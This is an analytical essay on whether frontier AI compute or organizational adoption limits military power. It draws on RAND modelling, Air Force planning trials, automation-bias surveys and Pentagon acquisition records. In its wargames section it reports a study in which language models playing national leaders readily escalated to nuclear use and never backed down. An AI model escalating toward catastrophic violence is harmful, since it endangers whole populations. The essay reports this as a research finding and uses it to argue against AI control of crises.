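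Aschenbrenner doubts that chip controls alone would keep China out. He wrote in 2024 that China's 7-nanometer chips would be good enough, that electrical power and industrial mobilization would be the binding constraints on the largest clusters, and that China could steal the algorithms, which he credits with at least half of AI progress.

The belief that compute decides military power may be dangerous whether or not it is true. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a government that expects a rival's AI to threaten its survival could accept a risk of nuclear war to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centers, and they regard this threat as a potentially stable form of deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies protect their projects well against hacking and sabotage,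 the remaining threat is a missile strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that weaker states losing ground might automate the decision to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. All of these reactions could begin before the leading state had built its new weapons.

### Four ways stronger AI could speed adoption

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses the case of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks that slow the American armed forces' adoption of AI. The claim that AI would overcome such obstacles combines four different mechanisms.

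| Route | Barriers it would lower | Barriers it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Automated weapons research | Too few scientists, slow design work | Physical tests, materials, factories, new tactics |
| AI that writes integration software | Too few engineers, old and incompatible systems | Missing data, security approval, permission to connect |
| AI that does scarce staff work | Too few analysts, planners and instructors | Trust, legal responsibility, officers' authority |
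| Automated production | Factory labor, cost per weapon | Raw materials, explosives, machine tools, time to build plants |

Automated weapons research gets the most attention. Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". That is most plausible for software weapons, since an AI can test a cyberweapon on a copy of its target thousands of times a day. A missile seeker has to be tested in flight. Engineers can simulate much of that flight, but a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements behind it, and few exist for a really new design. Aschenbrenner concedes that such frictions could slow progress, but he thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would find ways around them.

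Frontier models would probably help soonest with software integration, because programming is one of the things they do best and armed forces are short of programmers. Dotterrer says companies pay six- and seven-figure salaries to the engineers who can adapt a general model to a military problem. The US Army trains some of its own, but he reports that officers in its AI Scholars program get worse promotion results than the rest of the force, because the program takes four years out of a tight career schedule. An AI that did these engineers' work would remove the shortage, but it wouldn't make one command share its intelligence with another or create sensor recordings that nobody saved.

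AI could also replace scarce staff directly. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system that worked at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 on courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to a commander. This route most directly challenges the theory of adoption capacity, because a force that can't train enough planners could use software instead.

Trust is the main obstacle on this route, and part of the problem is statistical. If a model makes no serious errors in n independent trials, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is under one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 trials without a serious error. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but evaluators would need just as many trials to show that it met this standard. According to Dotterrer, the Pentagon now wants to integrate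 new commercial models within thirty days of release. Evaluators would then have to run a hundred trials a day for each use and start again with the next model. AI could run simulated trials that quickly, but commanders would have to trust the simulator, which is easier for a supply schedule than for a war with China.

Automated production is the route where the evidence looks worst for the compute argument. Scharre (2026) puts Ukraine's drone output at about four million a year, against about 50,000 for the US Army. Ukraine's drones are mostly small and cheap, so the gap in firepower is smaller than the gap in numbers. But the US has the most AI compute in the world, so a shortage of compute can't explain the 80-fold gap in numbers. If the Army's figure doubled every year, it would take more than six years to reach Ukraine's present rate. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories that multiply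 rapidly, but somebody must first build the robots, the factories and the power supply.

A hypothetical program shows how the routes combine. The months are invented, and the stages run one after another.

| Stage | Without AI | With a weaker model | With the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and data connections | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Plans, manuals and training courses | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Security approval and budget | 6 | 6 | 6 |
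| Live testing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Production | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total months | 36 | 23 | 20 |

In this example, AI cuts the program from 36 months to 20. But the best model saves only three months compared with the weaker one, and even an infinitely fast model would leave 18 months of approval, testing and production. Only the adoption time saved by having a better model than a rival bears on whether to deny that rival chips.

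The compute argument is stronger if only the best model can do the software work at all. The weaker side would then need 36 months while the leader needed 20. But if the weaker side's models reach that threshold nine months later, it can wait, start then and finish at month 29, nine months behind instead of sixteen. If both sides face equal obstacles, waiting limits the lead in the field to the lead in models. The lead can grow beyond that only if the better model speeds up the leader's AI research or removes obstacles that the weaker side never overcomes.

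The 18 months aren't fixed either. Security approval and budgeting are human decisions, and a frightened government could shorten them in a week without AI. Wartime pressure could therefore shorten adoption considerably for both sides. The remaining delay would come mostly from the physical work of testing and production, which is harder to speed up.

### RAND's four competitions

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, has studied future war under the assumption most favorable to the compute argument. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines a world where, as ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* puts it, human brainpower is no longer a bottleneck. It compares quantity with quality, hiding with finding, centralized with decentralized command,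 and cyber offense with cyber defense.

AI helps an army find its enemy by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The RAND team thinks it could still thicken the fog of war, because AI could also manage deception by sending out decoys, faking radio traffic and moving troops while satellites are out of view. The team adds that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which puts it in a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because programs often find good approximate answers to such problems. The team's simpler argument, that even a superintelligent AI can't analyze information it doesn't have, is stronger.

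The same reasoning applies to command. Thinking is not the only constraint, because forward units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. The team therefore expects the present mixed system, in which senior commanders set goals and local units choose the means, to survive rather than give way to a single AI directing the whole war from headquarters. In cyber operations, AI might favor the defender by removing flaws from software before anyone uses it, but an attacker who took over a defensive AI would gain access to the whole network.

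The competition between quantity and quality can be worked out in numbers. One side has 300 excellent autonomous jets, each nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft. The other has 950 cheaper, simpler drones. The calculation uses an equation by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester from the First World War. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. With J jets and D drones,

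dJ/dt = −D and dD/dt = −9J.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that 9J² − D² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger term at the start wins. This is the square law, under which a side's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers. If the fight is a series of one-on-one duels, the linear law applies, and the drone side loses nine drones for each jet it destroys, however many drones it has.

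| Rule | 300 jets of quality 9 | 950 drones of quality 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 950² = 902,500 | Drones win with about 304 left |
| Linear law | 9 × 300 = 2,700 | 950 | Jets win with about 194 left |

ScienceBlog says that the jets kill nine enemies for every one they lose and that the drones win every time. Those statements don't fit together, because a force that killed nine for one would lose only 106 jets in destroying all 950 drones, which is the linear result. In the square-law battle the drones outnumber the jets, so the jets kill about 2.8 drones for each loss at the start and 2.2 over the whole fight. The 9 must be the quality of each jet relative to a drone when the two sides have equal numbers.

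The figure comes from the Me 262, Germany's first operational jet fighter, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D. The square root of nine is three, so the P-51Ds had to outnumber the Me 262s three to one to break even. The RAND team suggests that nine to one is about as large an advantage as anyone can expect over a capable opponent. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq lost almost a hundred tanks for every one the coalition lost, though aircraft destroyed many of Iraq's. Much of the dispute between the RAND team and Aschenbrenner is therefore about whether a lead in AI would produce an advantage more like the Me 262's or more like the coalition's in the Gulf War.

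The drones win only narrowly, since a fleet of 900 would draw. If the 950 arrived in two waves of 475, the jets would beat both and have about 200 left, because the drones would not all be shooting at once. Keeping a large swarm together under jamming is partly a job for AI, but that work runs on edge compute and radios, not on a data center. The square law also assumes that no shots are wasted, and it leaves out runways, fuel and range. Jets that could fire from beyond the drones' reach could destroy them with little risk to themselves.

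In this model, better AI means higher quality, and its one great advantage over production is that a software update can reach every aircraft overnight. An update that raised the jets' quality from 9 to 10.1 would give them the victory, but the other side could reverse it with four more drones. Doubling the jets' quality to 18 would raise the number of drones needed for a draw from 900 to 1,273, so an army can offset a doubling in quality with about 41 percent more aircraft, if its factories can supply them.

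Cost also favors quantity. The RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as an uncrewed fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If the 300 jets cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones would cost as much as 202 of them. With equal budgets, the drones would outnumber the jets 4.7 to 1, an advantage that the square law turns into 22, well above the jets' 9. Under the linear law it would remain 4.7, and the jets would win. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* says a force twice as large was only twice as powerful before machine guns and modern artillery, and four times as powerful afterward. Whether the larger, cheaper force wins depends on which law the next war follows, and real air battles probably fall somewhere between the two.

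If the square law is roughly right, production will be the binding constraint for armies with similar AI. The winning side in the example lost 646 drones in one battle and would have to replace them to fight the next one at full strength. That takes motors, airframes, explosives and factory space, as well as commanders who will accept such losses and buyers who won't load a cheap drone with expensive equipment. The RAND team concludes that using AI well will be as much an organizational challenge as a technological one. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, another RAND publication, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) also want the Pentagon to change its culture to become more agile. According to the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy*, the United States doesn't field enough drones to survive the losses that a major war with China would probably bring.

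## Experiments and surveys with officers and AI tools

The RAND calculations depend on assumptions about how much AI would improve a force. In a few experiments, researchers try to measure the improvement by giving people and software the same military task.

The best-known experiment took place in August 2020, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its AlphaDogfight trials. A program from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun duels. The program always knew exactly where its opponent was, which a real pilot doesn't, and it used head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid. DARPA first had AI fly a modified F-16 against a crewed one in September 2023, with safety pilots aboard, and didn't publish who won. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a pilot in another DARPA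 test switched off his AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers watch battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft in combat, work without AI. The developers then build tools for the same job, and the Air Force compares the results. Six companies and one military team took part in each of the two trials with published figures.

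| Trial | Task | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan whole courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude gave the DASH 2 figures to The War Zone. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports 30 times as many options, compared with Claude's figure of roughly three times, so the two were presumably counting different things. It also reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Claude was more cautious and said that some of the options weren't viable, such as a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

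The DASH 3 result is more impressive, but the comparison favors the software. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the 97 percent is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent is typical of human crews. Even if all seven tools were equally good, luck would put the best score above the average. Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, doesn't give the average tool's score, the number of plans or who the judges were. The organizers also added weather by hand, announcing airfield closures and delays, although weather had caused problems for the software in DASH 2. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

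Writing plans faster doesn't necessarily speed up decisions, because somebody has to check the plans. If the software writes ten plans in a minute and an officer needs three minutes to check each one, the whole process takes 31 minutes, longer than the 19 minutes a crew needed by hand. An officer who trusts the software enough to check only its top choice finishes in four. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH 3 participant, described some of the outputs as roughly 80 percent solutions and a good starting point, so her crew still had work to do.

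In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools from the earlier trials in a larger trial called MASH. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but finished five or six in that time with the software. This is one officer's estimate, and a week of practice probably explains part of the gain. In July 2026, another DASH compared runs with and without the companies' tools, but Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or quality.

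DASH is good evidence that software can do narrow planning jobs much faster than officers, but it offers little evidence about frontier compute because the published results don't identify the models or give the amount of computing they used. In DASH 2, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of one tool's recommendations that were valid from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so at least some of the errors could have been fixed without a bigger model.

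### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System, which later helped select targets in the Iran war, through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The software combines satellite and other sensor data, highlights possible targets and passes each strike request up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff.

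The figure is widely cited, sometimes inaccurately. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but she compared staff numbers. She based the comparison on interviews and on watching one development exercise, and doesn't give scores for either cell. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps fired at practice targets with the benefit of two more decades of improvements in satellites and networks. The count of 20 staff also excludes the engineers at the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. The corps very likely saved a lot of labor, but nobody can say how much of that saving came from AI.

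Probasco thinks building the system was perhaps more an organizational achievement than a technical one. Developers released new versions every 90 days, in time for exercises that quickly exposed failures. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. The officers in charge understood artillery, AI and government contracting, a rare combination. This supports the view that AI's military value depends on adoption, but Probasco studied a success, and other units with similar officers may have failed.

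A 2026 CSET study of two other jobs, ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air missions, found that the main obstacle was getting the data rather than writing the software. Much of the data exists only in individual units' PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets. A better model could read those slides, but only after somebody gives it access.

### Do officers trust the software too much or too little?

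Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both errors can kill people. Failures in the Patriot air-defense system's automated tracking contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after rejecting the ship's own correct identification of the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and her co-authors.

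*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

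People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 percent for the most knowledgeable. The decline is less solid than the rise. In the fitted model, switching depends on a knowledge score B, which runs from 0 to 1, through the term

1.289B − 1.547B²,

which peaks at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. The 16 percent applies to a perfect score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. So for most people, knowing a little more about AI went with relying on it more. If that relationship is causal, a short course in AI could make some soldiers more credulous.

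In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Of all the easier AI trials, including those with correct advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent, according to the researchers' regression. The cadets had less reason to defer to the AI, because they got 77 percent right in practice while the public group got 52 percent, barely better than chance. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference. But the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the cadets' training can't be credited with the whole difference.

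The researchers also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That number is probably far too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, although the researchers say they kept only trials in which it contradicted the person's first answer. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, which makes about 520 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and changed nothing would count as having rejected the advice.

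For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in hypothetical military AI systems. He randomly varied nine features of the systems, including accuracy, human control, civilian deaths and regulation. Officers rated their trust from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The average was 0.59 for the least accurate systems and 0.70 for the most accurate, a difference of less than half a step. Officers also trusted AI more if it had some human control and international regulation, which a better model doesn't provide.

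In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko reports usable survey answers from nearly a hundred senior officers. Nearly 500 cadets training at civilian universities took the same survey a month later. They were more trusting than the officers and more willing to accept inaccurate systems that helped the mission. Both groups were giving opinions about hypothetical machines, and a commander under fire might behave differently.

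### Language models in wargames

The wargame studies test whether a language model makes the same choices as an expert. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, play through a US-China crisis near Taiwan. They then told three OpenAI models to simulate such teams, with 80 games for each setup.

The researchers tested whether models and human experts chose each of 21 possible actions about equally often. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this count, the more capable models were no closer to the experts, although a nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that two groups behave alike. Telling the models that the players they simulated were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference to their choices.

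Models newer than GPT-4o don't look obviously safer. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models readily crossed the nuclear threshold, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare, and none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English and asks whether models would show more restraint in another language.

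In both studies, the models replaced the decision-makers instead of advising them. The results are a good reason not to put a language model in charge of a crisis, but they don't show whether a president or general makes better decisions with a better model.

### An experiment that would separate the two answers

No public study varies the model or its compute while keeping the organization the same, or varies the organization while keeping the model the same. DASH compares software with no software. In the 18th Airborne comparison, the technology, the organization and the war all differ. Lamparth and colleagues varied the model but did not study it within a military unit.

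A better experiment would randomly assign crews to two groups. Ordinary crews would get standard training and whatever data their units already had. Prepared crews would get several months of practice, clean data feeds and clear authority to act on the software's advice. Every crew would then do comparable tasks with both an older open-weight model and the newest frontier model, in random order and through the same interface, without knowing which model they were using. Judges who also didn't know would count the correct decisions per shift and subtract a penalty for each serious error. The scores below are invented.

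| Average score | Ordinary crew, older model | Ordinary crew, newer model | Prepared crew, older model | Prepared crew, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If adoption is the binding constraint | 40 | 45 | 70 | 85 |
| If a better model can replace preparation | 40 | 65 | 70 | 75 |

In the top row, the newer model adds 5 points for an ordinary crew, while preparation adds 30. The newer model helps prepared crews more, so a lead in models would matter more as adoption improved. In the bottom row, the newer model adds 25 points without any preparation, as the compute argument predicts. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that AI's fit with its human team matters more than the model's reliability, and this experiment would test that too.

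The important question is whether the newer model's advantage differs between ordinary and prepared crews, and testing this takes far fewer crews if each one uses both models. Suppose the difference is half a standard deviation of crew scores. An experiment that gave each crew only one model would need about 500 crews to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent level. If every crew uses both models and the scores with the two models have a correlation of 0.8, about 52 crews would be enough, because the differences in skill between crews mostly cancel out.

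The experiment should also vary inference compute by giving the same model a tenth of its usual compute in some runs. If scores barely fall, inference compute isn't what limits performance on that task. Varying training compute is harder because two models usually differ in their data and algorithms as well, so the best option is to compare two sizes of model from the same developer.

A trial of finished tools would still not test whether better AI speeds up adoption itself. The Pentagon could test this by giving some units the frontier model and others the older one at the start, letting each unit use its model to connect its data, write procedures and train its staff, and timing how long each takes to reach a fixed standard. If the units with the frontier model reached it months earlier, that would be the strongest evidence so far for the compute argument.

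Kreps (2025) warns in *AI on the Frontline* that exercises can make AI tools look readier for war than they are. The experiment therefore needs an opposing team that jams radios, plants false data and changes tactics. Kreps also suggests giving several units identical inputs and comparing their responses, which would show how much results depend on the unit. The Air Force already has much of what the experiment requires. Its researchers have built government-owned software, called an orchestrator, that runs competing companies' tools behind one screen, so they could swap the model without changing what the crew sees.

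## How long the Pentagon takes to field new technology

The Air Force's planning experiments lasted two weeks each, but getting a working tool to every unit that needs it takes far longer. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gives some idea of how much longer. It found that major weapons programs now take just over 12 years on average from program start to a first usable capability.

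Fielding time runs from a program's formal start to initial operational capability, when some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. GAO looked at 75 programs. The 43 that had reached that point took 132 months on average, and another 17 are expected to average 149. The other 15 have no date or a classified one. The average across the 60 programs with dates is about 137 months, or 11.4 years, so the headline figure seems to describe only the unfinished programs.

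The figure understates adoption lag in some ways and overstates it in others. It stops at the first few units, well before a force uses the system effectively at scale. It also leaves out programs that never deliver, such as the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle that the Army canceled after more than seven years of development. But programs generally make GAO's list by costing more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy, so the list is full of submarines, missiles and satellites, which have little in common with a planning tool that runs on a laptop.

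OCX, the software meant to control GPS satellites from the ground, is the best case on the list for the compute argument. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling it after more than 13 years and $7 billion. Frontier models are good at writing and debugging code, so they might have shortened the work by years. But GAO had found in 2019 that the program wasn't acting on feedback from users, and faster programming wouldn't have fixed that.

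Some delays have nothing to do with technology. The Army also took twelve years to settle on a new fitness test, from the start of work in 2013 to the final version in June 2025, according to Steckler.

### From requirement to unit

A new system normally goes through seven steps before a unit can fight with it. Software can skip parts of most of them.

| Step | What has to happen | What a software tool can skip |
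|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Officials define what the force needs | Most of the detail, since developers can change the tool after release |
| Budget | Congress approves the money | The wait, if a unit already has a license |
| Contract | The Pentagon picks a supplier | A new competition, if an existing contract covers the tool |
| Test | Users try the system in realistic conditions | Flights and live firing |
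| Security approval | Testers look for weaknesses and an official accepts the risk | Little at first, more for later updates |
| Training | Soldiers learn to use and maintain it | Maintenance, and most of the course for a simple tool |
| Doctrine | Commanders decide who uses it, for what and on whose authority | Nothing |

In the traditional process, officials fix the requirement, cost and schedule before design begins, and GAO warns that this can produce systems that are obsolete on delivery. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a separate software pathway the preferred route for weapons software. The pathway uses agreements with the product's future users and shorter requirements documents.

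Funding is harder to speed up, because Congress would still have to vote on a budget request even if an AI drafted it in minutes. The Pentagon announced Replicator 2, an effort to buy defenses against small drones, in September 2024. *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Pentagon planned to request the funding in its budget for fiscal 2026, a year that began in October 2025, a year after the announcement. GAO has also criticized the incentives programs face once they have money. They rush to commit funds before another program gets them, and they often measure success by spending.

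The Pentagon also has a fast track for prototypes and early purchases, meant to take five years at most, but it seems to be fast mainly for technology that already works. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technology, and several have ended without producing anything a unit could use. The F-15EX fighter, an update of an old design, reached full-rate production within five years.

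Federal law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. Testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, according to a RAND estimate that Steckler cites. Testing a planning tool requires no flight hours, and its developers can rerun most tests overnight.

Cyber testing is harder to avoid because every pathway requires it. GAO describes six phases, from a study of the system's requirements and weak points to a mock attack on a unit using the system. More capable AI would probably help, since it can search code for flaws much faster than a person.

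Army operators of larger drones need at least a year of training before they fly real missions. The Army's new course on small attack drones takes three weeks, and some Marine Corps courses take two days. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot of a small attack drone needs about three months to become minimally effective, so the three-week and two-day courses may be too short.

Doctrine is easy to overlook because it isn't a product that someone has to deliver. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. The update was finished and available, but he lacked guidance and practice. The Navy did not set up a center to work out how to use unmanned systems until September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*).

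The Pentagon can also field software before making it a formal program, which reverses the usual order. Maven, the targeting software, was already in wide use while Pentagon leaders were still turning it into a formal program, but nine years had passed since work on it began.

The official sequence leaves out the work of connecting AI tools to the data they need. An Army program manager said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabeled, and a Navy technology officer said that warships save only a tiny share of the data they produce. The Army could use more compute to label its data, but compute can't recover data the Navy never saved.

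The Pentagon's finance office has found a partial way around its old accounting systems. After eight failed audits, chief financial officer Jules Hurst concluded that modernizing them all within two years was impossible. His staff instead copy data from 70 critical systems into one platform, where AI can help match up the transactions (Vincent 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*). This approach would be harder to apply to a targeting network, because its data are classified and can be out of date within minutes.

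### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler is a former Army aviation officer who now works at GovAI, a research organization. His August 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment sorts the obstacles into eight groups. He drew on his own service, on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities, and on a single case study, of autonomous drones. He also judged which obstacles would remain in a total war with a rival such as China. The last column of the table, on whether better AI would help, does not come from his paper.

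| Barrier | Example | In a total war | Would more compute help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection models on small devices do about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions | Eases, but the hardest problems may remain | Yes, by training better small models |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Falls after early losses | No |
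| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed a drone and another managed its warhead | Falls quickly | Only with paperwork |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly blocked the retirement of an aging surveillance drone | Falls first | No |
| Industrial challenges | American firms depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Largely remains | Little, in the short run |
| Testing | The Navy spent six years developing and testing an unmanned helicopter after its first flight | Shrinks to a minimum standard | Partly, through simulation |
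| Integration | Units received new drones without guidance on using them | Largely remains | Partly, with software and teaching |
| Oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to strike in one war and up to an hour in another | Loosens somewhat | Little, because the wait depends on rules |

The waiting times in the last row come from Iraq in the early 2000s and Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Permission took up to twelve times as long in Afghanistan, despite better technology, because the rules were stricter.

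Steckler cites the delivery of F-16s to Ukraine as an example of something war can't speed up. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send the fighters, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterward. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine could not fly them consistently for several more months. Ukraine was fighting for survival and the aircraft was decades old, so a lack of urgency and immature technology explain little of the delay.

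Interviews and a single case can show that a barrier exists, but not how many months of delay it causes or which barrier would slow adoption next if it were removed. The eight groups also overlap, and Replicator, the Pentagon's first big effort to buy cheap drones, appears under four of them. Steckler chose drones because he considers them among the hardest uses of AI to adopt, so his list probably overstates the obstacles to adopting office software. He expects software to face institutional resistance and integration problems too, which fits the warship captain's decision.

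### Four programs

In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with drones. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, said this raised the mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. In 2014 the Army began putting Apaches in the same units as an older surveillance drone, the RQ-7 Shadow. It saw this as a temporary replacement for the scout helicopters it was retiring, and it already knew the Shadow.

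The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews, already overloaded, also had to troubleshoot the connection. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat zones. The Army still kept the program going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea.

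Better AI could have taken over some of the crews' work, but it couldn't have made the Shadow fly in bad weather. The longer delay was in abandoning the pairing. Junior officers knew early on that it didn't work, but they had few ways to report this, and the Army promoted people who reported success. A model might have spotted the pattern if officers had written honest reports and it had access to them.

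The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, took about eight years to go from an urgent request in 2011 to Navy clearance for operations in 2019. Funding and contracting took only about one of those years. The Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft first flew in 2013, but development and safety assessments took another six years. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to retire it.

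AI might have saved more time on the Fire Scout than on the other three programs, since engineers could have moved some of the six years of work into simulation. But even if AI had halved those six years, the Fire Scout would still have arrived five years after the urgent request. The accidents also suggest that the Navy needed better testing as much as faster testing.

In 2023 the Biden administration promised that its Replicator initiative would deliver several thousand expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2024 the Pentagon had contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts (Albon 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*). By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled against Russian jamming.

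Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, used the services' existing money to avoid creating a new budget line. But the services insisted on their own slower contracting methods, and a committee of the services chose the drones. Steckler adds that American industry couldn't produce enough. Better AI might have helped the Switchblade cope with jamming, but it wouldn't have increased the number delivered. This account depends heavily on two insiders, who had reason to blame the system around them.

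LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, went from contract to combat in well under a year. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company that may have had only 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025. On December 3, Central Command announced the first squadron's deployment to the Middle East. The drone was first launched from a ship on December 16, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea*. American forces used it against Iran on February 28, 2026.

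SpektreWorks was fast partly because much of the design already existed. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, reports that the company adapted LUCAS from a target drone it had built to imitate Iran's Shahed-136, and that it is priced at about $35,000. Measured from the autumn of 2022, when Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine, the time the United States took to field its own version was almost three and a half years, still far less than 12.

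Production limited the number of LUCAS drones available from the start. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the military had shipped what it had, and DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* put the stock in the dozens. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, wouldn't tell reporters how many it had fired, according to DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones ‘remain ready’*, so the public can't judge how much the drones contributed to the strikes.

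Plans to mass-produce the LUCAS attack drone came in March 2026, after its first use in combat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). In November the Pentagon was still trying out new ways to build it. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) describes a $9 million contract for the company Machina to prove that its robots can make the drone at remote sites. AI could eventually raise output through robots like these, but they have yet to do so at scale.

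### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon abolished JCIDS, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, through which the services had to justify what they wanted to buy. It also replaced its program offices with executives who each control a portfolio of related weapons, which should prevent the split that hampered Replicator. Steckler worries that without JCIDS companies may not know what to build. He points out that a single office has run the F-35 fighter since 2001, but the program still fell more than a decade behind schedule and ran $250 billion over its expected cost.

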